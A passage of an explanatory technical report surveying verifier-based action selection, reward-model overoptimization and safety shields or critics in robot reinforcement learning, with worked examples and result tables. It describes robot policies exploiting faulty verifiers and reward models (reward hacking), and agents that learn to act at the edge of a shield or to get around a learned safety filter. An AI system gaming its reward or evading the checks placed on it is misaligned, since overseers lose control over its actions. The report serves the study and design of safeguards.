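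VERITAS raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percent in simulation and 35 percent on physical robots. In simulation, using more than eight proposals brought no further gain. Zhang and Shah note that a line drawn at the start may fail if the scene changes quickly, and that the verifier can't select a good action unless the generator proposes it. The score also doesn't account for collisions, so a gripper could knock over a glass and still score well if it followed the line.

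In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) train a small verifier on the generator's own attempts at a task. The verifier predicts whether an attempt will succeed, or how soon, based on the situation and the proposed action. It raised success rates by 25 to 80 percentage points on five tasks with a physical two-armed robot, using 60 recorded attempts per task and ten proposals per decision. On 11 simulated tasks where the generator performed badly, the average success rate rose from 25.5 to 56.3 percent.

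The method depends on the generator producing varied proposals, so in some experiments the researchers stopped its training early to keep it random enough. It also depends on whose attempts the verifier learned from. The researchers trained one generator on demonstrations by people of mixed skill and another on expert demonstrations, then swapped their verifiers. The table gives success rates with a success classifier and ten proposals.

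| Generator and task | No verifier | Verifier trained on its own attempts | Verifier trained on the other generator's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skill, handing over a hammer | 56.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Mixed skill, fitting a square onto a peg | 78.2% | 86.0% | 79.8% |
| Expert, fitting a square onto a peg | 90.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The swapped verifier erased most or all of the gain in the first two rows. It did far more damage when the system used it to adjust actions directly toward higher scores, which cut success on the hammer task from 56.6 to 13.6 percent. Best-of-n did less harm, probably because it can only return actions that the generator proposed.

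### How many proposals help

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 10,000 actions for the same moment and measured how far the best one was from a human demonstrator's action. This error fell steadily as they sampled more actions, by 59 percent for one generator. The result assumes a perfect selector, so it shows how good the best available proposal was, not how good a learned verifier's choice would be. Their actual system chooses among 16 proposals in about 0.65 seconds. It raised success from 35 to 60 percent in 40 trials on unfamiliar physical tasks.

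In the same trials, an older verifier from *Steering Your Generalists* (2024) lowered success to 30 percent. In that paper, it had raised a different generator's success from 24 to 44 percent. Its training included pessimism about unfamiliar actions, but that did not prevent the drop in these trials.

Learned verifiers can keep improving results when given more than a handful of proposals to choose from. In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on a generator's own attempts, giving extra weight to moments when the generator's proposals differed most. Success on long simulated tasks was 83.5 percent without selection, 84.0 percent with 4 proposals and 89.3 percent with 32.

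### Sixty tasks and three faulty verifiers

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the verifier is wrong in a known way. They used 60 simulated cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot arm must complete a task without grasping objects wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands. One fixed generator proposed up to 75 action sequences at each decision. They ran each case ten times per setting.

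The verifier is a physics simulator that predicts the next five steps of each proposal and gives it two scores. The safety score ranges from −1 to 0, where 0 means the simulator predicts no violation. The task score ranges from −1 to 1 and measures progress toward the goal. The robot executes the proposal with the highest average of the two scores, then chooses again. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so it can include 40 selections from 3,000 proposals.

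The researchers put three errors into the verifier and left the robot's actual surroundings unchanged. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. In the table, safe completion means finishing the task without any violation.

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
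|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 proposals, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75 proposals, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75 proposals, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| 75 proposals, the three errors pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 proposals, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selecting actions with a faulty verifier did not make results worse. The faulty verifiers kept about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. Their drop in violations, from 10.3 to 9.1 percent, is small enough to be chance.

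Increasing the number of proposals made results worse in some groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82 percent with 30 proposals to 70 percent with 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. When the task was to hand over a soda can with noisy positions, the robot completed five of ten episodes with 5 proposals but only one of ten with 75. When the task was to place a banana with an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from four of ten episodes with 5 proposals to eight of ten with 50, although the robot finished the task every time.

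Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, because they showed the effect, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is. The samples are also small. The fall from 82 to 70 percent is a difference of six episodes out of 50. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77 to 64 percent. Even if nobody had picked the group for its drop, that would be about the smallest drop that is hard to explain by chance.

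That example also differs from overoptimization as this report defines it, because the average winning score fell too. In any given situation, the best of 75 proposals should score at least as high, on average, as the best of 30. The robot must therefore have reached situations in which all its options scored lower, which cannot happen when a system chooses a single answer to a question.

The noisy verifier shows the winner's curse more clearly. With 75 proposals, its winning actions scored 0.190 on average, but only 0.020 when the researchers rescored them without noise. In a frying pan task, going from 5 to 75 proposals raised the winning score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the noise-free score fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier but always did with the perfect one.

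### Removing unsafe proposals before ranking

Averaging the two scores lets a high task score offset a predicted violation. A violation predicted in one of the five steps lowers the safety score by 0.2, so an action with one can still be chosen over a violation-free action if its task score is more than 0.2 higher. A stricter rule first removes every proposal with a predicted violation and then ranks the rest by task score. Khattar and colleagues call this safety-first selection, and many people would expect a veto to work this way.

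They applied safety-first selection to saved decisions from 400 episodes with noisy positions, using the first 5 of each decision's 75 proposals, then the first 10, and so on. The rule never picks an action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe, but it sometimes picked unsafe actions that the verifier had missed. This happened at 95 decisions with 5 proposals and 161 with 75, or about 0.7 and 1.2 percent of the roughly 13,000 decisions. In separate runs with the other two errors, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Those runs used the averaged score, but safety-first selection would also have picked these unsafe actions, because an action with no predicted violation can have the highest averaged score only if it has the best task score among such actions.

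If a safe movement and one that would brush a person's hand both have no predicted violations and the same task score, no rule that uses only those two scores can tell them apart. That requires other information, such as a reading from another sensor.

A safety margin makes the verifier less likely to approve a dangerous movement, but checking more proposals raises the chance that at least one passes, as retries do with a filter. Suppose the verifier approves a movement only if it predicts at least 20 centimeters between the arm and a person's hand, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. A movement that would hit the hand passes 2.3 percent of the time. If 75 proposals would all hit the hand and the errors are independent, at least one passes 82 percent of the time.

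Ranking makes extra proposals dangerous when only a few of them are unsafe. Suppose 2 percent of proposals are unsafe shortcuts that pass the verifier and make the fastest progress. Ranking picks a shortcut whenever one appears, which happens 10 percent of the time with 5 proposals and 78 percent with 75. If the robot picked at random among the proposals that pass, the chance would stay near 2 percent however many it drew, but it would lose the gains from ranking. Picking at random from the top-ranked fraction of those that pass is a compromise.

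Extra proposals also make the fallback less likely to start. The veto rejected every proposal at 268 decisions with 5 proposals, at 68 with 10, and at none with 50 or more. The researchers left these decisions out of the counts, so some of the extra missed choices may come from decisions where a robot with fewer proposals would have had no action to take. They did not test whether stopping there would have been safe.

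*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) covers robots that abstain when all their proposals are bad. A learned predictor of failure met its 5 percent risk limit on 86 percent of resampled data splits. Signals from inside the generator take less compute, but they failed when the system made its proposals by adding random noise to an action, because they measured the noise instead of the generator's uncertainty.

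### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies, both with 75 proposals. The first, softmax selection, sometimes passes over the top-scoring action. The table compares the best result for each error with the result of always taking the top score.

| Error in the verifier | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
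| Arm too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each error needed a different setting, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same episodes they report, so the real gains are probably smaller. Two results beat the perfect verifier's 49.8 percent. That may be chance, but the perfect verifier also looks only five steps ahead, so its score isn't an upper limit.

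The second remedy reweighted the safety and task scores for the best average outcome on saved decisions. On the hardest human-safety tasks with an arm that responded too strongly, it reversed the earlier decline. As the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75, safe completion rose from 80 to 86 percent and violations fell from 6 to 4 percent. But over all 57 test cases with this error, the improvement was only one or two points. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2 to 48.8 percent and raised violations from 3.2 to 5.1 percent.

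With noisy positions, the safety predictions were too poor to improve the average score, so the fitting procedure set their weight to exactly zero, which disabled the veto. Safe completion rose by two points, but violations also rose by almost one point. A developer who tunes weights this way should set a minimum safety weight or limit violations separately. The new weights also changed how sharply the rule favored high scores, so these results do not isolate the effect of the balance between safety and progress.

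Because the researchers injected the errors, the study shows the winner's curse more directly than it shows the effects of extrapolation. For example, the position noise was no larger for unusual movements than for common ones, whereas a learned verifier may be least accurate on actions unlike its training data.

### When the robot learns its scores from people

Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested learned scores in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their generator imitates recorded demonstrations. At each step, it plans the next 20 steps, and the system makes 256 noisy copies of that plan. A reward model trained on preference labels scores the copies, and the system executes the first action of their weighted average. In what the paper calls hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan. An exact simulator predicts where each plan leads, so the reward model is the only faulty part.

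In a simulated task of opening a drawer, the generator alone achieved a true return (the total reward over an episode) of 898. Hard search with a perfect reward model raised this to 1,090. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated labels, the return fell to 504, and the drawer opened in 11 of 20 runs. With 300 labels from a person, it fell to 216, which is 76 percent below the generator alone, and the drawer never opened.

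Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the reward models' weaknesses. The model trained on the person's labels ordered 97 percent of held-out pairs correctly, the best result in the study. Its weakness came from 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. Plans that differ only by noise are just as similar, so the search depends on the comparisons that people find hardest. The model trained on 500 simulated labels had a held-out accuracy of 88 percent, but among the system's own proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. If both are normally distributed, it ordered about 52 percent of those pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

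In recordings, the robot failed to open the drawer with either set of labels. With the simulated labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered but the reward model rated highly, which is a case of extrapolation. With the human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle. The predicted return fell in the human-label case, and Bakshi and Bose interpret this as a winner's curse, in which the robot keeps choosing plans that look good only until it plans again.

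Plain best-of-n also did harm on both tasks tested when the verifier was trained on 500 pairs. Choosing among 16 or more proposals then gave worse results than executing a single noisy action. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every number of proposals. In another task, opening a window, search helped however few labels the reward model had. The damage therefore depends on the task and the data. The successes of Attarian and colleagues and of Park and colleagues are consistent with this, because their verifiers learned from attempts by the same generator they judged.

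Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a search can lose when the reward model's errors have a known spread σ across the proposals:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

Here s measures how far the choice departs from picking at random. It is about 16 for taking the best of 256 plans and 1.7 for drawing at random from the top quarter. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted gains are about 2.8 and 1.3. Taking the best plan is then certain to help on average only if σ is below 0.18. Drawing from the top quarter is certain to help on average even with errors up to four times as large.

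To estimate σ, the developer has someone rank 100 pairs of the system's own proposals and counts how often the reward model's rankings match. If they match no more than half the time, the system stops selecting and averages all the proposals equally. When the person's rankings were correct, the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs with either reward model. When the person who had labeled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check could not reveal a bias that the person shared with the reward model. When a second person ranked the pairs instead, it opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

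These results come from simulated tasks with small reward models, and most rest on ten runs. There is little to compare them with. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 robot verifiers and found no shared benchmark for how easily a search can exploit each one. Luo and colleagues, whose robot learned to open the wrong drawer, measured exploitation during training rather than during action selection.

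Labels on the system's own behavior helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the search with it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834 with the same total number of labels. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five reward models raised it to 975, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels. The penalty had also worked on its own with the 500 simulated labels, when the robot opened the drawer in all ten runs, but with the human labels the robot opened it in only one run in ten.

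## Shields and safety critics in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's proposals change as it learns, so a veto model trained on its early behavior soon has to judge unfamiliar actions. The first shields avoided this problem because they were not learned. Their developers used a model of how the environment can behave to calculate in advance which actions were safe.

### A shield computed from a known model

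In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a specification of what must never happen and an abstraction, which is a coarse description of everything the surroundings might do. In their example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and 1 to 2 liters per second flow in when the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

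The agent can learn whatever schedule saves the most energy, but the shield stops it from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and the tank would not have room for them. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow could drain 3 liters.

Nobody writes these limits by hand. They come from treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings, which Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a backward search:

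1. Mark every state that violates the specification.
2. Mark every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. At run time, allow an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked states.

Every unmarked state has at least one safe action, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state never runs out of them. The guarantee holds for every agent, including an untrained one, and for every proposal, however unusual. A correct shield never accepts an unsafe proposal, so selecting for proposals that pass the shield cannot let unsafe ones through.

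The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If a worn valve lets in 2.5 liters per second, opening it at 93 liters could raise the level to 100.5. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield counts as having won the game once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the guarantee no longer applies after that. A developer should log such events and treat them as alarms. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a robot out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that its cameras recognize an obstacle.

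### When some risk is unavoidable

A warehouse robot can't rule out every collision if other machines sometimes behave erratically. Probabilistic shields therefore allow an action if the risk afterward is low enough. In the version that Koenighofer and colleagues describe, that risk is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available and allow it if

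δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest available risk

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a 2 percent risk when the safest action has a 1 percent risk, and a 40 percent risk when the safest action has a 20 percent risk. It always leaves the agent an action, but when even the safest action is risky, it may allow a very dangerous one.

Small risks also add up. A shield with a fixed risk limit checks whether the agent could still be careful after an action, but the agent may never be careful. If a shortcut has a 10 percent chance of a crash and the limit is 10 percent, the shield may allow the shortcut every time. After four shortcuts, the chance of at least one crash is 34 percent.

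Jansen and colleagues count how often other robots make each move in each kind of situation and use the observed frequencies as probabilities. A move that never appears in the records gets a probability of zero, so the shield treats it as impossible.

### Replacing estimates with sets of possible dynamics

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence interval for each probability instead of a single estimate. Suppose another robot turned into the aisle in one of 50 recorded encounters. The estimate is 2 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 percent. With 10 turns in 500 encounters, the estimate is still 2 percent, but the upper end of the interval falls below 4 percent. The shield assumes the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow.

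The shield also tracks a risk budget, so small risks don't add up unnoticed. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent chance of a crash, a shortcut has a worst-case risk of 4 percent, and waiting carries no risk. After one shortcut without a crash, the remaining budget is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96, or 6.25 percent. After a second safe shortcut, it is 2.3 percent, which is too little to allow always taking a third. The agent may still take the third with a probability of up to 58 percent, because the shield limits the average risk of a randomized choice.

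If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits stays within the limit. The guarantee therefore holds however strongly the agent optimizes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, the best permitted policy comes close to the best safe policy as the intervals shrink.

The experiments tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Shields built from single estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met it, but earned less when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is stronger evidence than the measured safety rates,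 which are rough because each evaluation had only 15 episodes.

The method needs a finite description of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. No number of observations can prove a move impossible, so the developer must also know which moves can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible move. The intervals describe the environment at the time of sampling, so they give no protection if the warehouse floor later becomes slippery.

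### How a learned safety value goes wrong

Counting how often each move occurs is impractical when the robot's input is a camera image. A safety critic instead uses a neural network to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe after taking an action in a given state. One common way to train it on recorded steps is to move each estimate toward a target:

target = 0 if the action led to a collision; otherwise the highest estimate for any action in the next state

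The highest estimate may belong to an action that no robot ever tried there. Suppose that robots in the records always braked when they met another robot in a narrow aisle, and that braking avoided a collision 60 percent of the time. None of them swerved. A swerve would always hit the shelves, but the error spreads as follows:

1. The network has to give swerving some estimate. It has only seen robots swerve on open floor, so it predicts 0.95.
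2. The target for driving down the aisle is the highest estimate in the next state, which is now 0.95 for swerving instead of 0.60 for braking.
3. The next update passes 0.95 back to the decision to enter the aisle.
4. The records contain no swerve in the aisle, so no later update corrects the estimate.

A shield that requires a safety probability of 0.90 would now let the robot enter the aisle. If the robot then met another robot, the shield would choose the swerve because it rates that action safest, and the robot would crash every time.

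This is extrapolation error, a term Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). Overestimates spread because taking the maximum selects them and ignores most underestimates. As in best-of-n, having more options makes it more likely that one is overrated. An agent that could keep experimenting would try the swerve, crash and correct the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning cannot make this correction because it learns only from a fixed set of records.

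### Restricting actions and lowering estimates

The first remedy is to let the update consider only actions that the records support. In a simple version, a second model estimates b(a), the probability of action a in the records for that state, and the target becomes

target = highest estimate among actions with b(a) ≥ τ × (largest b in that state)

If τ is 0.1, an action qualifies only if it is at least a tenth as common as the most common one. In the aisle, only braking qualifies, so the target is the correct 0.60. However, the critic can never recommend a better action that nobody tried, and b is a learned estimate.

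The second remedy keeps all the actions but lowers the estimates of unsupported ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add a penalty to the usual training loss in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With Q(s, a) as the estimate for action a in state s, a common form is

loss = average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × [average of log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q for recorded actions]

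The sum covers all actions in a state, so its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. To reduce the loss, training lowers the highest estimates and raises those of recorded actions. In the aisle example, the penalty initially lowers the estimate for swerving and raises the one for braking by equal amounts. The recorded outcomes keep the braking estimate near 0.60, but nothing counteracts the penalty on swerving, so that estimate keeps falling. A large α makes the critic more cautious, while a small one may leave overestimates in place.

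Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to shields in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021). Their critic predicts the probability of failure, F, so being conservative means predicting too much of it. They reverse the sign of the penalty:

added loss = α × [average F for recorded actions − average F for the agent's own actions]

While the agent explores, the system samples actions from it until the critic predicts a failure probability below a threshold. Retrying after each rejection selects for unsafe actions whose risk the critic still underestimates. The critic can also keep blocking a safe action, because blocked actions produce no data that could correct the error.

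### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A robot can also learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) uses one to shield an agent. The shield simulates several futures for a proposed action and blocks the action if too many of them contain a violation. The method needs no handwritten model but loses the formal guarantee. If the shield finds no safe alternative, the agent takes a random action, which is a poor fallback for a real machine. An untrained world model may also label everything unsafe, causing the shield to block the exploration that would correct the model, so He and colleagues turn the shield on only after the model's loss levels off.

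World models also extrapolate badly. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a simulated car driving toward a danger zone that the world model's training data never covered. The model predicts that the car will reach the zone and then jump to a safe place. A filter that plans with this model learns that driving into the zone is safe.

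Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier gives each state a margin, which is negative for known failures. The safety value V is then

V(z) = min(margin of z, highest V of the next state over all actions)

This formula leaves out a discount factor used in training. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The formula also takes a maximum over actions, so it favors any action for which the world model predicts an impossible escape.

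To find unfamiliar actions, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. The measure separates these differences from the randomness that each network predicts in the outcome, because a noisy but familiar action is not a reason to stop. It also takes the action into account, not just the state. The imagined escape ends in a state that looks ordinary, so a detector that checked only the predicted state would miss the problem.

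They set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. For each of the 100 recordings of the block task described below, they found the level that 95 percent of the steps stayed below, and they used the 96th lowest of these levels as the threshold. At least 95 percent of new recordings of the same kind should then have no more than 5 percent of their steps flagged. This guarantee limits false alarms but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar and dangerous action, because the calibration data contained no examples of those.

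Finally, they change the margin to

new margin = min(old margin, κ × (threshold − disagreement))

where κ is a positive scaling factor. Disagreement above the threshold makes the margin negative, so the filter treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. Because V looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which it could only escape through unfamiliar territory. In the aisle, the filter would no longer count the swerve as a way out, provided that the networks disagreed about it.

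### Tests with a car, blocks and Jenga

In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues trained the world model only on 1,000 safe drives, so every failure was unfamiliar. The filter detected 95 percent of the unsafe states. When they raised the disagreement threshold by 0.3, it detected only 43 percent. A detector that used only the latent state detected 56 percent.

They then simulated a robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They trained the filter on 3,000 attempts by the same agent it would guard. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

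| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO, another conservative method | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| World model, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model, known and unfamiliar failures | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary world-model filter, but the filter replaced five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. The conservative methods did worse than either world-model filter, and COMBO replaced more than half of all actions without reducing failures. Another version of the filter, which did not separate disagreement from expected randomness, had slightly fewer failures (18 percent) but left 28 percent of attempts unfinished.

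One attempt in five still failed with the filter in place. The test also used an agent that had finished training without the filter, so it does not show what an agent would do if it trained against the filter and could learn where the filter was wrong.

Seo and colleagues used a physical robot arm playing Jenga to replay the actions from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary one. Only 90 of the 720 attempts in the training set showed a collapse.

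### Halting when no action is familiar

The filter may itself propose an unfamiliar action. Seo and colleagues therefore add a final check:

1. If the agent's action leads to a state with a high enough safety value, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, consider the filter's fallback action.
3. If the networks' disagreement about the fallback is within the threshold, carry it out.
4. If not, halt and ask a person for help.

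In the Jenga task, the disagreement stayed below the threshold when the target block's color was changed, and the filter still worked. When the camera images changed much more, the disagreement stayed too high even for the fallback, and the robot halted.

A robot arm playing Jenga can usually stop where it is, but a car on a highway would need a fallback like the verified braking movement that Zhong and colleagues propose. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even on familiar transitions, and this check would miss those errors.

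### A critic that looks half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of coming steps. The labels record what happened in earlier attempts, so training doesn't spread errors by taking a maximum over untried actions. Failures become rare as the agent improves, so the researchers store them separately and draw 80 percent of each training batch from that store.

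Five critics judge each state and action, and the system averages the lowest 40 percent of their estimates, a measure called conditional value at risk. If the critics give safety probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, the mean is 0.77, but the system uses 0.55. The shield then changes the proposed action just enough to satisfy a safety condition:

new action = proposed action + a × shortfall / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

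The vector a is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, the shortfall is how far the proposal misses the condition, σ is the critics' disagreement and λ is a constant. Disagreement lowers the safety estimate, which makes the shield act sooner, but it also appears in the denominator, which makes the correction smaller. With the published λ of 1,000 and a σ of 0.3, disagreement shrinks the correction negligibly if a has length 1, but by almost half if a has length 0.01. The correction is therefore reduced most when the critics disagree and predict that changing the action will make little difference to safety.

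In simulation, the robot trained on flat ground and then faced pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground. It completed more episodes than an unshielded agent or one with a shield that looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, and 50 steps often made the shield too cautious. (The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so a developer who copies the method should test this choice.)

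Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, the critic warned of a fall about 30 steps ahead and labeled 8 percent of unsafe episodes as safe, while SafeFall warned 12 steps ahead and mislabeled 17 percent. On uneven ground, the critic missed 18 percent of unsafe episodes. It also raised more false alarms. These error rates are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of about 60 percent for both predictors, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Ju and colleagues report no test on a physical robot and give no formal guarantee.

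### Agents at the edge of the shield

An agent trained with a shield has little reason to leave a safety margin of its own. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind, using shields that limited the risk of hitting a building to 0, 3 or 5 percent. With a limit of zero, the drone flew around the buildings and earned less reward. With 3 or 5 percent, it flew between them, only slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. At both of these limits, it learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone.

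The agent may also keep proposing actions that the shield rejects. When a shield replaces an action, the developer has to decide what reward to give the agent's original proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the proposal gets the replacement's reward, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always turns them into safe actions. Punishing unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they stop. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. This conclusion rests on an argument, not an experiment, but removing the shield would let every remaining unsafe proposal through.

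If a shield offers the agent only safe actions, the agent never tries the forbidden ones, so its preferences among them are arbitrary when they become available.

A change in the surroundings can be just as dangerous while the shield is still on. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 meters per second and can slow by 2 meters per second every second. It needs 1 meter to stop, so the shield forces it to brake 1 meter from an obstacle. The robot earns more reward for arriving early, so it learns not to brake before that point. On a new floor where braking is a quarter weaker, the robot needs 1.33 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at 1 meter per second. A robot that had learned to brake at 1.5 meters would have stopped in time.

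Ju and colleagues make the agent less dependent on the shield by also training it to propose actions close to the corrected ones. The shield should then intervene less often, but it makes only the smallest correction that meets the safety condition, so the agent still learns to act near the safety limit. A developer who wants a safety margin can train the agent with a stricter limit than the deployed shield enforces.

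### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a known model | No agent violates the specification | The model includes everything the surroundings can do | Long detours, or no shield at all if safety can't be certain |
| Robust shield | Every permitted policy stays below a risk limit, with a stated confidence | A finite set of relevant states, and surroundings that haven't changed since sampling | Many samples, and lower rewards when data are scarce |
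| Conservative safety critic | None for an individual action | A penalty strong enough to offset overestimates | Blocks some good actions and may never learn that they are safe |
| Uncertainty-aware latent filter | Few false alarms on familiar recordings | New recordings resemble the calibration set | Replaced 38 percent of actions in the block task |
| Receding-horizon critic | None | Disturbances similar to those in training or tests | More false alarms, and overcaution with a long horizon |

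Only the first two guarantees still hold when an agent trains against the shield, because they cover every policy at once. The latent filter's guarantee applies to recordings like those used for calibration, and an agent that learns to get around the filter will produce different ones.

Many robots need both a computed shield and a learned filter. A simple model can describe distances, speeds and braking well enough to compute a shield against collisions, but nobody can write down how every tower of blocks might fall, so that risk needs a learned filter. The shield should check the action after the filter has changed it, because the replacement could itself cause a collision.
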